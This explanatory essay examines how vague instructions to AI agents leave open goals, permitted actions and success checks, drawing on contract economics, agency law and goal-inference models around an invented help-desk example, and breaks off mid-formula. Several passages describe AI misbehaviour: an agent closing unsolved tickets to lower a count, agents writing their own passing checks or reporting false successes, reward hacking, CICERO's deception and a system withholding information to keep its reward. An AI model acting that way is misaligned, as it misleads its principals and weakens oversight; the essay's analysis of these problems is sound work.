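# Who decides what an instruction means when a machine carries it out

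## What a high-level instruction leaves open

A high-level instruction names a result and leaves whoever carries it out to settle most of the details, including which result the person wanted, what is permissible in pursuing it, and what counts as finished. Managers give such instructions to staff, clients give them to lawyers, and people increasingly give them to AI systems that can plan work and do it with software tools. When a machine does the work, it is often unclear who made these decisions, and sometimes nobody did.

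Take an invented example. The manager of a customer-support team has 1,000 open tickets, each one a customer's question or complaint that nobody has closed. On Monday she tells an AI system with access to the help desk: "Get the support backlog under control by Friday." She could reasonably mean at least three things:

- (A) Solve the customers' problems.
- (B) Bring down the number of open tickets.
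- (C) Sort the tickets so that staff handle the urgent ones first.

Under reading A, the system has to look into 1,000 separate cases and probably won't finish by Friday. Under B, it can merge duplicates, close every ticket whose customer has been silent for a month, and have the count down to 200 by Monday evening. Under C, it doesn't have to close any tickets, and the count may still be near 1,000 on Friday.

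The manager here is the principal, the person or body that gives the instruction and on whose behalf someone carries it out. The agent is whoever carries it out, in this case the AI system. A, B and C are readings, which are complete interpretations of the instruction, each definite enough to act on. A specification is everything that determines what counts as doing the task right, including the goal, the context, the constraints and the success criteria (the conditions someone checks to decide whether the task is done).

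Researchers who test AI agents on incomplete instructions divide the specification in much the same way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it into goal, context and constraints. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses goal, constraint, input and context, and puts the success criteria under the goal. The criteria are better kept separate, because one party may set the goal and another may write the test for it. Both teams start from a complete specification and remove parts of it, so they know what the right result would have been. The manager has no such document, and she may not have decided what she wants.

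### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

An instruction is ambiguous when its words support two or more distinct readings. In a software company, for example, "backlog" can mean unanswered customer tickets or the engineers' list of planned work, and one word from the manager would clear it up. Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more strictly than engineers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the term for words and phrases with several meanings. By that definition, "one of my sisters" isn't ambiguous when someone with three sisters says she is visiting one of them, even though the listener can't tell which. Similarly, "under control" may have a single broad meaning that A, B and C all satisfy. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, count any broad goal that allows several reasonable interpretations as ambiguous. Their looser usage is more practical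 for someone who has to act on the instruction, because the three readings call for different work.

"Under control" is also vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. Ten open tickets is under control and a thousand is not, but 300 is hard to judge. Asking the manager may not help, because she may have no number in mind. Even if she confirms that she means reading B, somebody still has to pick the threshold.

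Even when none of its words is ambiguous, an instruction is underspecified if it and its context omit information that the agent needs to choose one course of action. The manager hasn't said whether the agent may issue refunds or close a ticket without replying, or which customers have contracts that promise an answer within a day. How much is missing depends on the setting. The encyclopedia's example is an order of filet mignon that doesn't say whether the meat should be cooked, which is clear once we know whether the customer is in a restaurant or a butcher's shop. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, point out that a request to a software agent can likewise be underspecified in one context and complete in another. If the help desk has a written refund policy that the agent can read, the manager doesn't need to mention refunds.

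Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" more narrowly, for requests that nobody can complete without the missing information. They also found that removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a complete instruction for a different task, so an agent that receives it has no sign that anything is missing. Likewise, the manager's sentence would be exactly the same if she had meant only the tickets from paying customers and forgotten to say so.

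That leaves underdetermination, where all the available evidence, including words and behaviour, fits more than one goal. Suppose the agent searches a year of the manager's messages and finds that she praised her team every time the number of open tickets fell. In each of those weeks, the number fell because staff had solved customers' problems. The record fits A and B equally well, and another year of such weeks would not help the agent tell them apart. It would need evidence from a case where only one of the goals was met, such as her reaction to a mass closure of unsolved tickets.

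### The decisions somebody has to make

Whatever kind of gap the agent faces, the manager's instruction leaves four decisions open: which outcome she means, which actions the agent may take, how to check success, and who may accept the result or overrule it. The principal, the agent, or the agent's developer can make any of these decisions, and any of them can also come about without a deliberate choice. The table gives a possible example of each from the invented help desk.

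| Decision | The manager makes it | The agent makes it | The developer makes it | Nobody makes it deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome | She adds: "Solve the 200 oldest cases." | It picks B, because a count is easy to measure | Training has taught the model to favour the most literal reading | The help desk's front page shows the open count, and the count becomes the goal |
| Which actions | She forbids refunds above $50 | It treats closing silent tickets as routine | The software blocks messages to customers by default | An old login still allows the agent to delete tickets |
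| How success is checked | She telephones 20 customers | It writes a script that counts open tickets | The software ends the run when the model reports that it has finished | A dashboard turns green below 100, a figure that dates from when the team was smaller |
| Who may accept or overrule | She reviews the list before anything closes | It closes tickets first and reports afterwards | A built-in step holds every bulk change for approval | The manager is on leave on Friday, and the closures stand |

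People probably think least about the right-hand column, though it has long been part of the theory of delegation. In 1999 Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, listed four arrangements for verifying delegated work: the client keeps the check, hands it to the contractor, hands it to a third agent, or gives it up, so that nobody verifies the work. They added that the choice can be implicit in the parties' roles or earlier dealings. A manager can therefore give up the check without noticing.

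The decisions also affect one another. If the only check is a count of open tickets, the agent has a reason to work towards B whatever the manager meant, and a login that permits bulk closure makes B easy. Examining the decisions separately is still useful. Huang and colleagues score completion of the task apart from compliance with its limits, because an agent can finish the work while breaking the rules. In their runs, unclear or missing constraints reduced compliance far more than completion. The person with the right to make a decision may also not be the one who makes it. Economists call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over what happens real authority. A manager who may overrule any of 800 closures but reads none of them has only formal authority.

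### Why people leave things out

The manager has good reason not to specify more. If she wrote down the right treatment for each of 1,000 tickets, she would have done most of the work herself. She also couldn't write it down on Monday morning, because she hasn't read the tickets, and reading them is part of the job she is handing over. Falcone and Castelfranchi call a fully specified task closed delegation and an incompletely specified one open delegation. They argue that open delegation is often unavoidable because the work needs local, up-to-date knowledge that the client lacks. When the client delegates an outcome this way, she also leaves the contractor to find a plan and, sometimes, to choose between plans. The drawback is that a more capable and independent contractor is more likely to deliver something the client didn't expect.

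Language relies on leaving things unsaid. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) describes this using information theory. A task picks out, from all possible outputs, the subset that satisfies every constraint the user has, spoken or unspoken. The task's specificity, σ, is the least information about the user's intended output that a result must carry to fall in that subset with high probability. When all outputs are equally likely and the agent has to be right every time, σ is the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. For example, if a manager would be happy with 256 of the 1,024 equally likely plans an agent could follow for the week, she has to convey log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits. If only one plan will do, she has to convey 10 bits.

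A description in ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ bits, where σ measures how specific the user's requirements are and Δ is the overhead of using a general-purpose language for one special domain. Formal languages such as program code specify everything, whether or not the task requires it, so a formal description doesn't get shorter when many results would satisfy the user. Wagner and colleagues prove that there is therefore a threshold of specificity below which an instruction is shorter in ordinary language and above which it is shorter in a formal one, provided the formal language isn't too wordy.

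The calculation covers the length of the message but not the harm a wrong guess could do. That harm depends on why the speaker left something unsaid, and Wagner and colleagues distinguish indifference from other reasons. Sometimes the speaker is indifferent, as when the manager doesn't care what colour of label the urgent tickets get. In other cases she has a preference that she expects the listener to infer, or one that she will discover only when she sees the result. Or she may be relying on the listener's judgment, as when a manager tells an engineer to "handle the deployment". She has then left the choice to someone else, but some choices would still be wrong. The instruction alone doesn't show an agent which of these cases applies. The manager's sentence leaves out both the colour of a label, about which she has no view, and closing a major client's complaint without a reply, about which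 she would have a strong one.

### The model and the software around it

A language model on its own could not work on the backlog. It takes in text and produces text, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that a model cannot edit files, run tests or remember yesterday's session. Those abilities come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop of actions. An AI agent in the current sense is a model plus a harness.

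The harness runs the model in a loop. It places the manager's instruction in the model's context window, the limited stretch of text the model can process at once, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a request to use one of them, such as a search for tickets older than 30 days. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. Then the model writes another request, a question to the manager, or a final report that ends the run. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires four things for software to count as a harness: this loop, an interface to tools, active management of what enters and leaves the context, and at least one control that doesn't rely on the model following instructions.

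Whoever builds the harness has therefore made some of the four decisions before the manager writes the instruction. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when execution may stop. Whether the model can ask questions also depends on the harness. Pu and colleagues had to give their agents a special tool for questioning a simulated user. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) seems to overstate the harness's role in claiming that it, rather than the model, determines what an agent can perceive, how it acts and how its work is verified. Huang and colleagues paired five models with four harnesses and found that the same change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. Developers also train frontier models with particular harnesses, so the two shape each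 other. "The developer" in the table is therefore often two companies, and may be three if the manager's own IT department configured the tools.

### What a machine changes

A temporary worker with the same instruction would fill the same gaps, but she would work slowly and in view of her colleagues. If she closed a dozen unsolved tickets, someone would probably speak to her about it. An AI agent may take dozens to hundreds of actions in sequence, which is how Pu and colleagues define a long-horizon workflow. Its principal is available to answer questions, but each one breaks her concentration and delays the work, and too many reduce her confidence in the agent. The agent is therefore under pressure to guess and carry on, and a wrong guess on Monday morning becomes the basis for the rest of the week's work.

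Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to step in once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

A bad guess does more harm when it is repeated at scale. Temporary workers' misjudgments vary from ticket to ticket and from worker to worker, but an agent that has settled on B can apply it to all 1,000 tickets in an afternoon. If the choice came from the model's training, the same agent may be making it at every other company that uses it.

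A high-level instruction can also leave open how the work will be tested. Coding agents already check their own work, and a support agent could likewise write its own definition of success. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent, similar to the one in the running example, that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved because it optimises the objective as written. If that agent also writes the check, the check will most likely count closed tickets, and the work will pass. De Macedo worries about agents reporting successes that never happened, and recommends using ordinary code to compare their claims with the real state of the system. That comparison would catch an agent that claimed 800 closures and had made none, but not one that had closed 800 unsolved tickets, because the number of open tickets really would have fallen.

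## Who has the right to fill the gaps

Suppose the manager discovers on Friday that the agent has closed 800 unsolved tickets. She never told it not to. Whether the agent went beyond its instructions or followed them in a way she dislikes depends on who had the right to decide what she left open. Economists and lawyers have long argued about that for human agents. Most of the economics starts from contracts.

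### Why contracts have gaps

Nobody can write a complete contract, which would set out what each party must do and what each receives in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

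Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions. A reward function scores what an AI system does, and training adjusts the system to score higher. The function is misspecified when the score departs from what people value. OpenAI, for instance, once rewarded a system for earning points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to keep circling through the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors have much the same causes as gaps in contracts. The help-desk examples in the table are invented.

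| Why a contract has a gap | Why a reward is misspecified | At the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| The parties don't foresee every situation | Designers don't foresee every side effect | Nobody thought about tickets from customers who have since died |
| Working out and writing more terms costs too much | More engineering and design cost too much | The manager could list 40 exceptions but writes one sentence |
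| A court couldn't observe or verify the condition | Nobody knows how to make a system learn the condition | A customer's relief leaves no reliable record |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward | The manager intends to look at the results on Wednesday |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Designers expect a third party to fill it | She assumes the legal department will handle requests to delete data |
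| A party stays silent to gain an advantage | Designers hide information from the system, or the system acts to preserve its reward | She doesn't mention that her bonus depends on the open count |

Lack of foresight and the cost of writing carry over to AI almost unchanged. Verification carries over less well, because a designer needs a technique by which a system can learn the condition, rather than evidence for a court, so this kind of gap shrinks as techniques improve. Strategic silence carries over least, because designers and machines don't bargain over the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede. They suggest two analogues: a designer may withhold information from a system during training so that it copes better with new settings, and a more advanced system that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information from them to keep the current one.

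They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, better drafting will reduce the gaps, but somebody will still have to decide what happens in the rest.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to large language models. It treats a contract as a pair, an action by the model and a reward function that scores the result, and allows either the developer or the user to be the principal. It says that a user who writes a prompt implicitly proposes a contract. The comparison is strained here, because the reward shapes the model during training, which the developer has usually finished before the user arrives. When the manager writes her sentence on Monday, she is adding a term to a contract whose reward function the developer wrote and she has probably never seen. Stanczak and colleagues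 note that such a function can give long answers high scores, so a model trained to be "helpful" may learn to write them.

### Residual control

Economists call the right to decide whatever an agreement left undecided "residual control". Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore, treat it as part of ownership. If a contract doesn't say how someone may use a machine, the machine's owner decides. The more detailed the contract, the less the owner has to decide. The manager's eight words leave almost everything undecided, so whoever holds residual control over the help desk also sets the goal.

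Under the theory, this control should go to the party whose unwritten decisions have the larger effect on joint profit. If that party is the agent, the best arrangement may be to sell it the firm, because an owner who collects all the profits has a strong incentive to choose well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for a machine is a reward that reflects the whole enterprise as well as the single task. A social network could reward its photo-tagging system partly for the size of the network, advertising revenue, employee retention, and the absence of bad publicity. They think such a reward would probably have reflected the harm when Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas.

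This seems a partial solution at best. Taken to the limit, it requires giving the machine the full set of human values, which nobody knew how to write down in the first place. A broader reward also widens the range of things the system might do. A support agent rewarded for company profit could reasonably conclude that the quickest way to control the backlog is to drive away the customers who write most often.

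Filling a gap can also make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks pull effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the creative problem-solving it can't measure, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, the manager might do better to give no number than to add "below 200 by Friday".

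At the help desk, residual control is divided between the company and the model's developer. The company owns the accounts and customer records, and the manager exercises its rights over them. The developer controls how the model was trained. If nobody has said what to do with tickets from silent customers, the company has the right to decide, but the model's training may determine what happens to those tickets before anyone at the company thinks about it.

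### How an agent can decide without the right to

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of that situation. Its model has a principal, an agent and at least three possible projects. The principal's best project earns her a profit B, and the agent's best project, which may be the same one, gives it a private benefit b. At first neither party can tell the projects apart, and each knows that at least one would do it serious harm, so a party that has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise its own probability by putting in more effort, but would rather avoid that effort.

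Suppose the principal keeps the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she chooses her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its favourite and she accepts, because the recommendation is good for her on average and she has no better alternative. The agent therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

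Suppose the manager understands one decision in five well enough to choose for herself (E = 0.2), and the agent understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). The agent then decides (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the manager decides 20%, and in the remaining 8% neither is informed. The manager holds the formal right to decide in every case and could overrule the agent at any time.

If the manager gave the agent the formal right to decide and the probabilities stayed the same, the agent would decide 90% of cases and the manager 2%, those where she is informed and it isn't. The transfer would change who decides in only 18% of cases, the share that both of them understand (E × e).

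How much the manager loses depends on how closely her interests match the agent's. Aghion and Tirole write α for the share of B that she gets, on average, when the agent's preferred project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her own effort. With B = 100, her payoff before that cost is 20 + 57.6 = 77.6 if α = 0.8, but 20 + 14.4 = 34.4 if α = 0.2.

Reading more tickets can leave her worse off, because a human agent may respond by doing less. The agent puts in effort up to the point where (1 − E)b equals the marginal cost of more effort. As E rises, she becomes more likely to overrule the agent's proposal, so the agent gains less from finding a good one. Suppose she doubles E to 0.4 and, in response, e falls from 0.9 to 0.5 (an invented drop, for illustration). Her payoff falls to 40 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 64, even though she is working harder. This trade-off between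 control and initiative explains why a principal may gain from staying uninformed or from giving away the formal right.

The trade-off applies to work in which nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with monitoring for wrongdoing such as embezzlement, where both sides already know what counts as wrong and closer supervision improves behaviour. Enforcing a ban on refunds above $50 is monitoring of this kind, but the trade-off does apply to deciding what "under control" should mean for 1,000 different customers.

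They also identify conditions that give a subordinate more real authority while the superior keeps the formal right, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. A manager with 1,000 tickets and a Friday deadline faces both overload and urgency. In a variant they call contingent delegation, the agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop it later, but with some trouble. She then steps in only when the better alternative is worth more than the trouble of stopping the work. If reopening closed tickets is laborious, she will let many poor closures stand.

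### Which assumptions fit an AI agent

The model's assumption about effort fits AI agents worst. The human agent in the model has to do the work of investigating, so it investigates less when it expects to be overruled. The company pays for an AI agent's computing time, and there is no obvious reason for the AI agent to look into fewer tickets because the manager may reject its plan. If e stays at 0.9 when the manager doubles her reading, her payoff rises to 40 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 80 = 83.2. A developer could accidentally recreate the human pattern, for instance by training an AI agent on tasks where rejected work earned no reward, however careful the investigation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the related possibility that more advanced systems might share less of the information that would help a person intervene.

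The private benefits that Aghion and Tirole list need reinterpreting for a machine: perks, new skills, the chance to show ability, and relief from tedious projects. A support agent has no career to advance, but its training may still have left it with leanings that the manager doesn't share. If training rewarded finished tasks, the agent may favour plans that can be finished by Friday, and α is then below 1, as it would be with a self-interested employee. Unlike the employee's self-interest, this leaning was put there by the developer, possibly without knowing it.

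The model also assumes that an uninformed agent admits it and recommends doing nothing, but an AI agent under pressure to carry on may guess. If it guessed whenever neither party is informed, which is 8% of cases, it would decide 80% of all cases. Another of Aghion and Tirole's reasons for delegating is to make the job attractive enough for the agent to accept, which has no clear equivalent for an AI agent.

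The reasoning about information therefore applies to AI too, but the main argument for accepting its result mostly doesn't. A human subordinate may learn more about the tickets if the manager stays out of the way. An AI agent doesn't respond this way, so her main remaining reason for not looking is the time it would take, which may be decisive with 1,000 tickets.

### What the law lets an agent assume

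Lawyers add that some gaps were never for either party to fill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase that later appears in her path. She walks around it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. The worker knows that her contract has implied terms, and that if she breaks them she could lose money, future work or her good opinion of herself.

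Under their proposal, the robot would have to predict what the people around it would condemn, rather than follow a list of such terms. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody would mind if it broke the vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would harm them. Predicting this is a different problem from learning what one user prefers. A manager who likes low complaint numbers might be pleased to see a bereaved customer's complaint closed unanswered, but most people would still think it wrong.

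Agency law covers how an agent should interpret its principal's words and conduct. The American Law Institute (2006), in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. The Restatement summarises judge-made law and isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, sets out section 2.02, which gives an agent actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when it decides how to act. An agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, but may not sell the principal's house.

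If an agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts of which the agent has notice, and its duty of loyalty. A principal's unstated intention doesn't limit the agent's authority if nobody could have inferred it. The agent also gains no authority from a sincere but unreasonable belief about what the principal meant.

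Imagine that the manager had hired a human contractor and that the two of them disagreed on Friday about what she had meant. The outcome would depend on what he knew:

- If he reasonably took her to want a lower count, and she had privately wanted every problem solved, he acted within his authority. Her disappointment doesn't change that.
- If she had told him last month that no ticket should ever close without an answer, he knew her meaning and had no authority to close them, even though her new sentence could bear the other reading.
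- If he should have realised that her words supported conflicting readings, he ordinarily had to ask before acting. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, takes this rule from the earlier Restatement (Second).
- If she had forbidden bulk closures and he thought them best for her anyway, he had no authority unless he could reasonably believe that she wanted him to disregard the ban. Boeglin stresses that an agent generally may not replace what the principal asked for with a view of her best interests.

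Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that a principal can also be bound by what an outsider reasonably believes about the agent's powers, if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a company's website tells customers that the help desk can approve refunds, the company may owe a refund that the manager had forbidden. The company may also ratify an unauthorized act afterwards.

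The correct interpretation of an instruction can change after it is given. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes the agent as an extension of the principal, with a duty to interpret instructions as the principal would wish at the time the agent acts. If a product fails on Wednesday and hundreds of customers complain, a contractor who keeps closing old complaints about that product can't simply rely on what the manager said on Monday. DeMott, who drafted the Restatement (Third) as its Reporter, also distinguishes two kinds of consent. A principal can authorize a broad range of acts in advance without foreseeing each one, and that consent may bind her even if she later wishes it didn't. Consent to disloyalty, however, must be specific and informed. "Get the backlog under control" could therefore authorize closures the manager never imagined, but it could not authorize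 the contractor to steer her customers towards his brother's firm.

Agency, by definition, requires the principal to control the agent. DeMott cites *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a California ballot measure tried to defend it in court as agents of the state. The Supreme Court held that they were not agents, partly because they answered to nobody in deciding which arguments to make.

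Section 2.02 relies on someone being able to judge later what was reasonable. For contractors, a court does this. The section also relies on notice, which is harder to apply to software. An agent that can search every message the manager has ever sent could be said to have notice of all of them, or only of those in its context window when it acted. On the first view, its authority to close tickets might depend on a remark she made two years ago.

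### The same dispute over government agencies

American public law has seen a long fight over who fills the gaps Congress leaves in statutes, which federal agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency carry out. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) was a dispute over the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could install new equipment without the strictest review if the plant's total emissions didn't rise significantly. Environmental groups wanted each piece of equipment treated as a separate source.

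The Supreme Court sided with the agency and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether Congress has settled the precise question. If the statute is ambiguous or does not address the question, the court accepts any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have chosen another.

Forty years later, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers on their boats, a requirement the statute didn't clearly allow or forbid. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. Judges can still give weight to an agency's experience, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion, with courts enforcing the limits of that discretion.

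Expertise is the main argument for letting the agency decide. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, gave the example of when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the statute on biological drugs, a question more for scientists than for judges. Unlike federal judges, agencies also answer to an elected president, and Congress may have left the gap because it expected the agency to fill it.

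But an agency that settles the ambiguities in its own statute can enlarge its own mandate. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Court applied *Chevron* even to questions about the extent of an agency's jurisdiction. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, and he later wrote in his majority opinion in *Loper Bright* that deference is perhaps least appropriate on the scope of an agency's own power. He also argued that ambiguity doesn't show that Congress meant to delegate anything, since Congress may just have drafted the statute badly or failed to foresee the question.

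Both arguments apply to the help desk. By Tuesday the AI agent knows more about the tickets than the manager does. That is a reason to let it decide which ones are duplicates, but a poor reason to let it decide whether "get the backlog under control" allows it to issue refunds, because that question is about its own powers. Expertise helps the agent do a task far more than it helps it judge the task's scope. The agent can also ask the manager what she meant until Friday, while courts can't ask Congress, so the case for deferring to the agent's reading is weaker than it was for the Environmental Protection Agency.

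### Whether AI agents can be agents in law

Current agency law doesn't cover AI agents. Under the Restatement, an agent must consent to its role, and the role is open to "any person". Boeglin accepts that AI systems cannot currently act as legal agents, take on fiduciary duties (the duties of loyalty and care that an agent owes its principal), or be sued for breach of contract. Legal scholars disagree about how much of agency law's approach would still work if developers and legislators borrowed it for AI.

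*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't say whether any platform will do, how often the agent must report or ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, or who pays if it causes harm. Kolt thinks agency law and the economics of delegation describe these problems well because they involve unequal information, discretion and loyalty. But he argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not be effective for systems that operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

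These difficulties all arise at the help desk. The company can't motivate the agent with a bonus or the threat of dismissal, and it gains nothing by suing the agent, which has no assets. A supervisor who could monitor five temporary workers can't follow a system that closes 800 tickets in an afternoon, and the explanation the system writes for each closure may not be the real cause.

Boeglin replies that the law can serve as a model for training even where it can't be enforced against the machine, because developers can build incentives and penalties into the reward. He suggests that a travel assistant should be rewarded for a customer's satisfaction after the trip, since one rewarded for completed bookings will simply maximise bookings. Training can also copy legal penalties, such as a court order that makes a wrongdoer hand over everything gained from the wrong. Boeglin applies this idea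 to CICERO, a system that Meta trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy honestly, but that deceived other players anyway. He thinks it might have stayed honest if winning by deception had earned it no reward. He adds that the economics of penalties assumes an actor who responds rationally to incentives, and that this isn't obviously less true of AI systems than of people.

This partly answers Kolt's worry, because training can give a system something that works like an incentive. But a developer can cancel the reward only for deception that somebody detects, so monitoring is still a problem, though now in training rather than in the workplace. It may be easier there, since a developer can stage the same opportunity to deceive thousands of times and inspect the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reached a similar view in 2018. They doubted that fines and lost business would transfer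 to machines, but saw a natural counterpart to guilt and shame in a system that assigns a loss to actions it predicts people would judge wrongful.

It also isn't always clear to whom the machine should be loyal. Boeglin says an assistant that books a hotel for a user should put that user first, even if another hotel would pay the developer a higher commission. But he also describes a chatbot that haggled over prices with visitors to a makeup company's website, and those visitors should expect it to be on the company's side. The support agent writes to customers on behalf of the company that owns the backlog, using a model that a third party trained. A customer who asks it for advice about a refund may not realise that it represents the other side.

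Kolt argues that the remaining problems call for new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability. Since software can't pay damages, liability has to fall on the companies and people around it, who respond to lawsuits and lost business. A court would then have to work out who was responsible for the 800 closed tickets, even though the manager, her IT department and the developer could each truthfully say they hadn't decided to close them. The manager wrote a vague sentence, the IT department left bulk closure switched on, and the developer trained a model that tends to lower the count rather than solve the problem.

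## How a machine infers the goal, and why the evidence cannot settle it

The agent has to start work on Monday with some view of what the manager meant, whoever has the right to fill the gaps. It has her instruction, the messages and records that the harness supplies, and the expectations the model learned in training. Linguists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how a listener can infer a goal from such material. But there are also proofs that the material never determines a goal by itself, so the inference always depends partly on someone's assumptions.

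### From words to meaning

People routinely mean more than they say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice imagined a motorist who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. She replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open, but he can conclude that she thinks it is, because otherwise her remark would be useless to him. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. The listener reaches it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice meant following four maxims: say what you believe to be true (quality), give as much information as the purpose requires (quantity), stay relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

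The rational speech acts model turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up from an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who hears an utterance u and believes only that it is true:

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, P(s) is its probability before anyone speaks, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". A speaker, S₁, chooses words for their effect on that listener, minus the cost C(u) of saying them:

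S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

The number α measures how reliably she picks the best words. A more sophisticated listener, L₁, then works backwards from her words to what she had in mind:

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may use only one word. Taken literally, "blue" fits two of them equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With α = 1 and equal costs, she would say "blue" for the blue circle one time in three and for the blue square one time in two. A listener with no prior preference therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. Scontras and colleagues point out that a strong enough prior can reverse this order. If the listener already thought the circle twice as likely as the blue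 square, the circle would be the more likely meaning, with a probability of 0.57.

The agent can apply the last formula to the manager's sentence. Suppose its priors are 0.5 for A (solve the customers' problems), 0.3 for B (reduce the number of open tickets) and 0.2 for C (sort the tickets by urgency). It also needs the probability that a manager who meant each of these would choose these words, out of everything she could have said. If she wanted problems solved, she would more often have mentioned the customers, and if she wanted sorting, she would probably have said "prioritise". "Backlog" and "under control" are natural words for a manager who wants a lower count. The table uses invented numbers that follow this pattern.

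| Reading | Prior | Probability of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solve the problems | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| B: lower the count | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| C: sort by urgency | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after hearing the sentence. B is now more probable than A, though an agent that acts on B will still be wrong four times in ten. The result depends heavily on the priors. If they had been 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same sentence would have left A slightly ahead, at 0.48 to 0.46.

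The middle column is also a guess. It assumes that the speaker weighs her words against the alternatives, but the manager may have typed hers in ten seconds between meetings. A fuller instruction would have taken her longer to write, so its absence is only weak evidence that she had nothing more specific in mind.

The manager's messages over the year praising lower ticket counts can't distinguish A from B, because they are equally likely under both. Even if the messages rule out C, raising the probability of A to one third and of B to two thirds, B stays twice as likely as A no matter how many messages the agent reads.

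### A stated target is evidence too

The manager might try to end the guessing by naming a target, such as fewer than 200 open tickets on Friday. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a machine should treat even an explicit reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

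In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight into the lava.

Their alternative is a formula for how likely Alice was to write a given reward, if she is roughly competent:

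P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

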